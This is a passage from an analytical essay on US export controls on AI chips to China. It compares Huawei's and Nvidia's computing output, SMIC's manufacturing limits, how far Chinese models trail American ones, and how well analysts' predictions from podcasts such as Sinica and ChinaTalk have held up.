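These problems could explain disappointing results, but if supporters blame every Chinese advance on a loophole, no result can count against the policy. McGuire does say what would make him reconsider. If China could meet its own demand for AI chips, he says, that would be "a different conversation". Lobbying and slow drafting won't disappear, so it makes sense to judge the controls as Washington actually runs them.

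Mallaby's most interesting objection was one that Triolo and Kuo had not stressed in 2022. He suggested that by treating China as the main danger, Washington may have lost its chance to get Beijing's help in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire said that officials had considered this and rejected it. They thought Chinese leaders saw arms control as a trick that had helped the US defeat the Soviet Union, and they considered a large American lead safer than joint management. Mallaby was less sure, because he had just met academics and company heads in China who took AI safety seriously. Washington never made Beijing an offer, so neither could show how it would have responded.

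The ChinaTalk guests also rejected the silicon shield argument. Miller noted that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan go into phones and computers, and only a small share are for AI. McGuire thought Chinese leaders would decide whether to go to war mainly on military and political grounds. Schneider suggested that an American lead in AI could make those leaders less confident of winning. Like the critics, the guests were guessing at Xi's thinking, but Miller's point about phone chips shows that the AI chip ban affects little of Taiwan's trade with China.

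### Chips, memory or machines

Heim, McGuire and Miller did not all give the same controls equal priority. Heim cared most about what China needs to make its own chips. He said that selling China EUV machines would alarm him much more than selling it AI chips, and that if he were in charge in Beijing he would ask for high-bandwidth memory before H20s. A finished chip soon goes out of date, while better machines and memory would help Huawei improve its own chips. Heim would have considered H20 sales in return for a real security concession from China, but he didn't think the 15 per cent of revenue Trump had negotiated from Nvidia counted.

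McGuire also calls the machines the foundation, and in 2025 he considered memory China's tightest constraint. But he wanted to withhold the finished chips as well. Heim was unsure how much AI would matter over the next few years and wanted to guard against the worst case. McGuire thinks a larger lead is always better, whether or not AI suddenly starts improving itself.

Miller asked more questions than he answered, and he didn't rank the three. He did point out that a ban on machines hurts toolmakers but protects TSMC from Chinese competition, while a ban on GPUs hurts Nvidia but protects American AI companies. That protection doesn't help the toolmakers, which, according to Schneider, had earned 30 or 40 per cent of their revenue in China in some years.

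Heim proposed renting computing power to China as a compromise. American companies would still get paid, and Washington could cut off access in a crisis. McGuire was open to this in autumn 2025, but by 2026 he regarded the cloud as a serious gap in the controls. The interim rule of November 2026 is closer to his later view.

### Who makes this case on Sinica?

Kuo gave the opposing view a segment in the December 2025 episode. The chapter list on his page shows that the segment, on the "good-faith case" against selling H200s, lasted just under seven minutes of an 85-minute show. Triolo was the only guest, so either he or Kuo had to make the case. Kuo told listeners that Triolo, "like me", had made no secret of his opinion of the controls. In his first full answer, Triolo called some of the opposition to the sale "hyperbole".

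That answer focused on which generation of chip China would get. Heim and McGuire would probably agree with much of it, and then ask how many chips China would get.

No defender of the controls appears as a main guest on the subject in Sinica's episode titles for 2023 or 2024. The 2023 list has Triolo on generative AI, and the only 2024 title that mentions the chip controls is for the episode with Triolo and Xu. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, came on in 2023 to discuss the "myths and realities" of military-civil fusion, one of Washington's stated reasons for the rules, but her view of the controls isn't clear from the title. The chip-related episodes from 2025 and 2026 described earlier featured Triolo, Chan and Sacks.

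Supporters of the controls may still have appeared on the show, perhaps in episodes with broader titles. They may also have spoken at a day-long conference on China, politics and technology at Johns Hopkins in April 2026, since Kuo's *Sinica Podcast* feed includes audio from it.

Kuo had "not seen a single person change their minds" over the H200. He suspected that people's views depended on how far they thought Chinese companies had caught up, how much they expected AI to matter and what they believed China wanted. These guesses are sensible, but a conversation between two people who already agree is unlikely to test them.

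Mallaby did change his mind about the controls, though not because of the H200. He had supported them in a long *Washington Post* essay, but began to have doubts when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025. He put those doubts to McGuire, who conceded the point about the cloud.

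## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or sped up Chinese chips?

The controls have probably done both. Triolo dislikes them, but he told AI Proem in July 2026 that "of course" they had kept Chinese companies from making GPUs as good as Nvidia's. He was less sure that they had held back Chinese AI models, and he argued that they had made China's toolmakers and foundries far more capable. The evidence for his first claim is very strong, but the other two are harder to check.

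### How much computing power Huawei makes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and computing, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Huawei chip is equivalent to about 0.59 of an H100, the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, while the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s.

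- Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = about 880,000 H100s
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = about 23 million H100s

Huawei's output for the year is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent on Epoch AI's range. McGuire did the same calculation in December 2025 with two guesses about Huawei's production. His high case has twice as many chips as his middle case, in the same mix, so halving the high case's share gives the middle case's.

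| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | 6.75 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Just under 4% |

The conclusion holds even if the estimated number of chips is far off. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, which was McGuire's high case for 2025. McGuire calculated that even with that many chips, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

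Many of those chips also needed foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, half will use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

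With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This supports Heim's view that withholding memory was more valuable than withholding the H20, and suggests that Washington's two-year delay in restricting memory seriously weakened the controls.

These figures measure arithmetic, where Huawei is weakest. Its newest chip, the 950DT, moves data in and out of memory about as fast as an H100, which helps when running a finished model. Epoch AI estimates the 950DT may equal Nvidia's far stronger B300 in memory speed per dollar.

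Software makes Huawei's position worse. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Triolo says the software has since improved. He told AI Proem that the delivery company Meituan appeared to have used 50,000 Ascends for a model with a trillion parameters.

Triolo also thinks that comparing single chips overlooks Huawei's skill at connecting them. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips into one system this year. That could partly make up for each chip's weakness, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well distant chips in the system communicate. It also has to make enough chips to fill the systems. On McGuire's high estimate, it could build about 600 systems by 2027.

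Huawei is doing much better in its home market. Its executive Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers. But Washington bans Nvidia's best chips from China and Beijing discourages buying the others, so Huawei's sales there are weak evidence of how it would do in open competition.

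### SMIC without EUV

Huawei's newest chips depend mainly on SMIC, which still has no EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

SMIC gets this far by exposing the same layer several times on DUV machines, which is slow and leaves more room for error. Triolo said over 90 per cent of its phone chips work, but a much smaller share of its AI chips do, because they are denser and more complicated. This is probably why Huawei's newer 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, so SMIC can sell more of what it makes. The trade-off is that the 950 is weaker than the 910C by McGuire's measure.

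In July 2026 Triolo expected SMIC to add a lot of advanced capacity over the next six months, perhaps doubling it. Chinese companies were already competing for the existing capacity. He had heard of a start-up that lost part of its promised allocation when a large internet company offered SMIC more money.

SMIC needs EUV lithography to get much beyond 5 nm. Reuters reported a Chinese EUV prototype in December 2025, but it had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even in DUV, China's lithography companies were aiming for only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

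China has made real progress, though. In July Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV. In October a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese. Its output was 15 watts, well short of what commercial chipmaking needs, and Li (2026) put mass production three to five years away in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Jo (2026) was similarly cautious about Chinese talk of a breakthrough in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

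Triolo's 2024 forecast of some success with commercial EUV between 2027 and 2030 now looks optimistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide and predicts commercial-scale EUV in the late 2030s and immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components. China may move faster than ASML did, because it has generous state support and can copy a method that ASML had to invent. Triolo could also be right about "some success" without it mattering much, since a Chinese machine might print a few working chips by 2030 and still be years from making them at commercial scale.

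Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that SMIC can fit more transistors into the same area without printing smaller ones. Triolo sees this as an example of Chinese engineers finding a different path. But the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

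### How far behind are the models?

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. By early 2025 it was already small enough that DeepSeek's release made people like Mallaby doubt the controls. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Kuo said that, on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 came close to the leading American models at some coding and agent tasks but did not beat them across the board. He called it "a genuinely notable release" but did not say the gap had closed.

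Analysts disagreed about the size of the gap that month. Before K3 came out, Triolo suggested on AI Proem that it might be only two or three months. He was thinking mainly of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that he said matched Anthropic's Fable on some benchmarks. After K3 came out, Polk said on the Trivium China podcast that Chinese models were much closer to the frontier than many people had thought. In the same conversation, Schaefer still considered them "relatively far behind the leading edge".

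The answer depends on the benchmarks, as Triolo acknowledged, and a company launching a model has an incentive to choose flattering ones. American labs also keep some of their strongest models from general release, so comparing public models can understate their lead. Triolo wondered whether a gap of two or three months even matters. It matters more when models are improving quickly, because the same number of months then means a larger difference in capability.

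Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese labs are only months behind. This is partly because Nvidia supplies customers all over the world, while a Chinese lab only needs enough chips to train one good model. McGuire accepted on ChinaTalk that China might be able to support one company as a real competitor, but he thought it would struggle to support a whole industry.

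Chinese labs also use American chips. Triolo said they were training models on rented Nvidia chips in Japan and Southeast Asia. They also have older Nvidia chips that they bought legally, and smugglers bring in others. Because a Chinese model may depend heavily on American hardware, its quality is a poor measure of what China could do without that hardware. The November 2026 rule on remote access is too recent to have shown much effect.

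Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese companies had done a lot of this and that Washington might sanction them for it. Schaefer thought officials were looking for a reason to go after Chinese models and hadn't settled on one. Kuo's notes for the K3 episode mention accusations in both directions. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, Chinese labs may find it easier to stay close behind American ones than to overtake them.

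Chinese developers act as if they need more chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Schaefer described Chinese AI companies begging for Nvidia chips from any source while Beijing delayed their purchases. Developers have also learned to be efficient because of the shortage. Triolo said DeepSeek is one of the few companies whose engineers can program the hardware directly, without Nvidia's usual software.

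In the August 2023 episode that The China Project transcribed, Triolo said Chinese companies were concentrating on models for particular industries, such as mining, railways and weather forecasting. Huawei liked to say that its models didn't write poems. Triolo thought general chatbots would come later, once regulators had decided how to license them. Kuo asked whether neglecting general models would put Chinese companies at a huge disadvantage in five or ten years.

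DeepSeek made that worry look outdated about a year and a half later. Triolo had also picked Baidu's Ernie Bot as probably the most capable challenger to ChatGPT, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot came up. By July 2026 he counted DeepSeek and Zhipu among the world's top four AI labs.

Open models helped Chinese companies cope with the chip controls, as predicted in the 2023 episode. Triolo described how Baidu and Alibaba were offering their customers Llama, which Meta had trained on its own chips. Three years later, American companies were using Chinese models, and Schaefer and Polk were discussing how Washington might stop them.

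### What China would have done anyway

Nobody can observe a China that had the same ambitions but faced no American controls. Schaefer said on Trivium China's *Dueling AI Development Strategies* in July 2025 that some people in Washington use this problem to dismiss the argument that chip sales would have kept China dependent.

Schaefer disagrees, and thinks anyone who was in China in 2018 would too. For years, she said, officials had pleaded with companies to develop Chinese operating systems and databases, but the companies kept buying American products because that was easier than doing their own research. She believes the effort would have succeeded eventually, but it was a "grinding, uninspired slog" until Washington acted against ZTE and Huawei. Company spending on research then rose sharply.

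This is useful first-hand testimony, though research spending can rise for other reasons too. Polk also agreed with Schaefer that China had realised it needed its own chip industry well before the October 2022 rules. If so, those rules made chips and machines harder to get for a country that had already decided to develop its own. Critics' complaint that export controls pushed China into doing so applies better to the ZTE and Huawei orders.

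Chip-design software offers a rough comparison. Schaefer said in Trivium China's May 2025 episode that Chinese companies had been working on it for 10 or 15 years, with little success. Chinese customers could still buy the American products, and most did. That fits her account of the slog, but the reason could simply be that the software is extremely hard to write. She had read that Cadence spends 40 per cent of its revenue on research. When Washington cut off supplies that May, she thought Chinese suppliers might double their share while Chinese chip designers suffered serious disruption. The restriction didn't last long enough to test this.

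Huawei is the best before-and-after case. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip, made by TSMC, that was the most powerful in the world on paper. Huawei then lost access to TSMC and, by his account, made no more AI chips until 2024. Its flagship is now about half as powerful as an Nvidia chip from 2022. Triolo says that Huawei kept its design team together, so it mainly lost access to a good factory.

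The controls made China's best AI chips worse but helped its chip factories improve. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC and might be a serious rival to Nvidia today, but SMIC would have had less practice at making difficult chips.

The same thing happened with machines and memory. Triolo said that Naura and AMEC now compete abroad with American toolmakers in a way that was "inconceivable in 2022", partly because Chinese companies could study the equipment American engineers left behind. In memory, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month in 2028.

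Beijing is partly responsible for this and for the chip shortage. At the Shanghai AI conference in 2025, companies that provide computing services told Triolo privately that they had instructions to use Huawei hardware and found it hard to work with. That month, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's commerce ministry said the Americans had decided this unilaterally, implying that Beijing hadn't asked for it. The cyberspace regulator then summoned Nvidia over possible security problems in the chip.

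Washington's new AI Action Plan had given the regulator a good excuse by proposing location tracking in advanced chips to catch smugglers. Schaefer pointed out that the United States had spent years worrying about hidden back doors in Chinese equipment and could hardly expect Beijing to welcome a tracker in American chips. She also suggested that Beijing might see the H20 as a "poisoned apple" that would weaken Chinese companies' determination to do without Nvidia.

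When Beijing turns away Nvidia chips, Chinese labs have less computing power, at least for now, so the American controls didn't directly cause all of the shortage. Schaefer would say that they still caused the rest indirectly, because Beijing no longer trusts American supplies. She also complained that Washington never gave China an "off ramp", meaning something it could do to get the controls lifted, so Chinese leaders had little to gain by slowing down.

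### Which predictions held up

Triolo's 2022 prediction that the controls would spur China on has held up well. His doubts about whether China could rebuild the whole industry at home have also held up so far. Four years later, SMIC still relies on foreign lithography machines, and Huawei still relies on foreign memory.

In 2023 he correctly predicted that companies would get around the controls mainly by stockpiling chips, buying through front companies and turning to Huawei's Ascend chips made by SMIC. DeepSeek's later experience showed that he was too optimistic in saying Huawei's existing chips could do "a pretty good job" of training large models.

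McGuire was right that Huawei could make many more chips than Washington expected and still fall far short of Nvidia. His forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 is almost the same as Epoch AI's.

It is too early to judge Triolo's date for Chinese EUV or Kuo's bet that China will leapfrog the United States by 2035, but two tests should come sooner. Once the foreign memory runs out, Huawei's production will show how much memory CXMT can supply. If Washington enforces its new limits on rented chips, Chinese labs will have to keep up with much less access to Nvidia chips.
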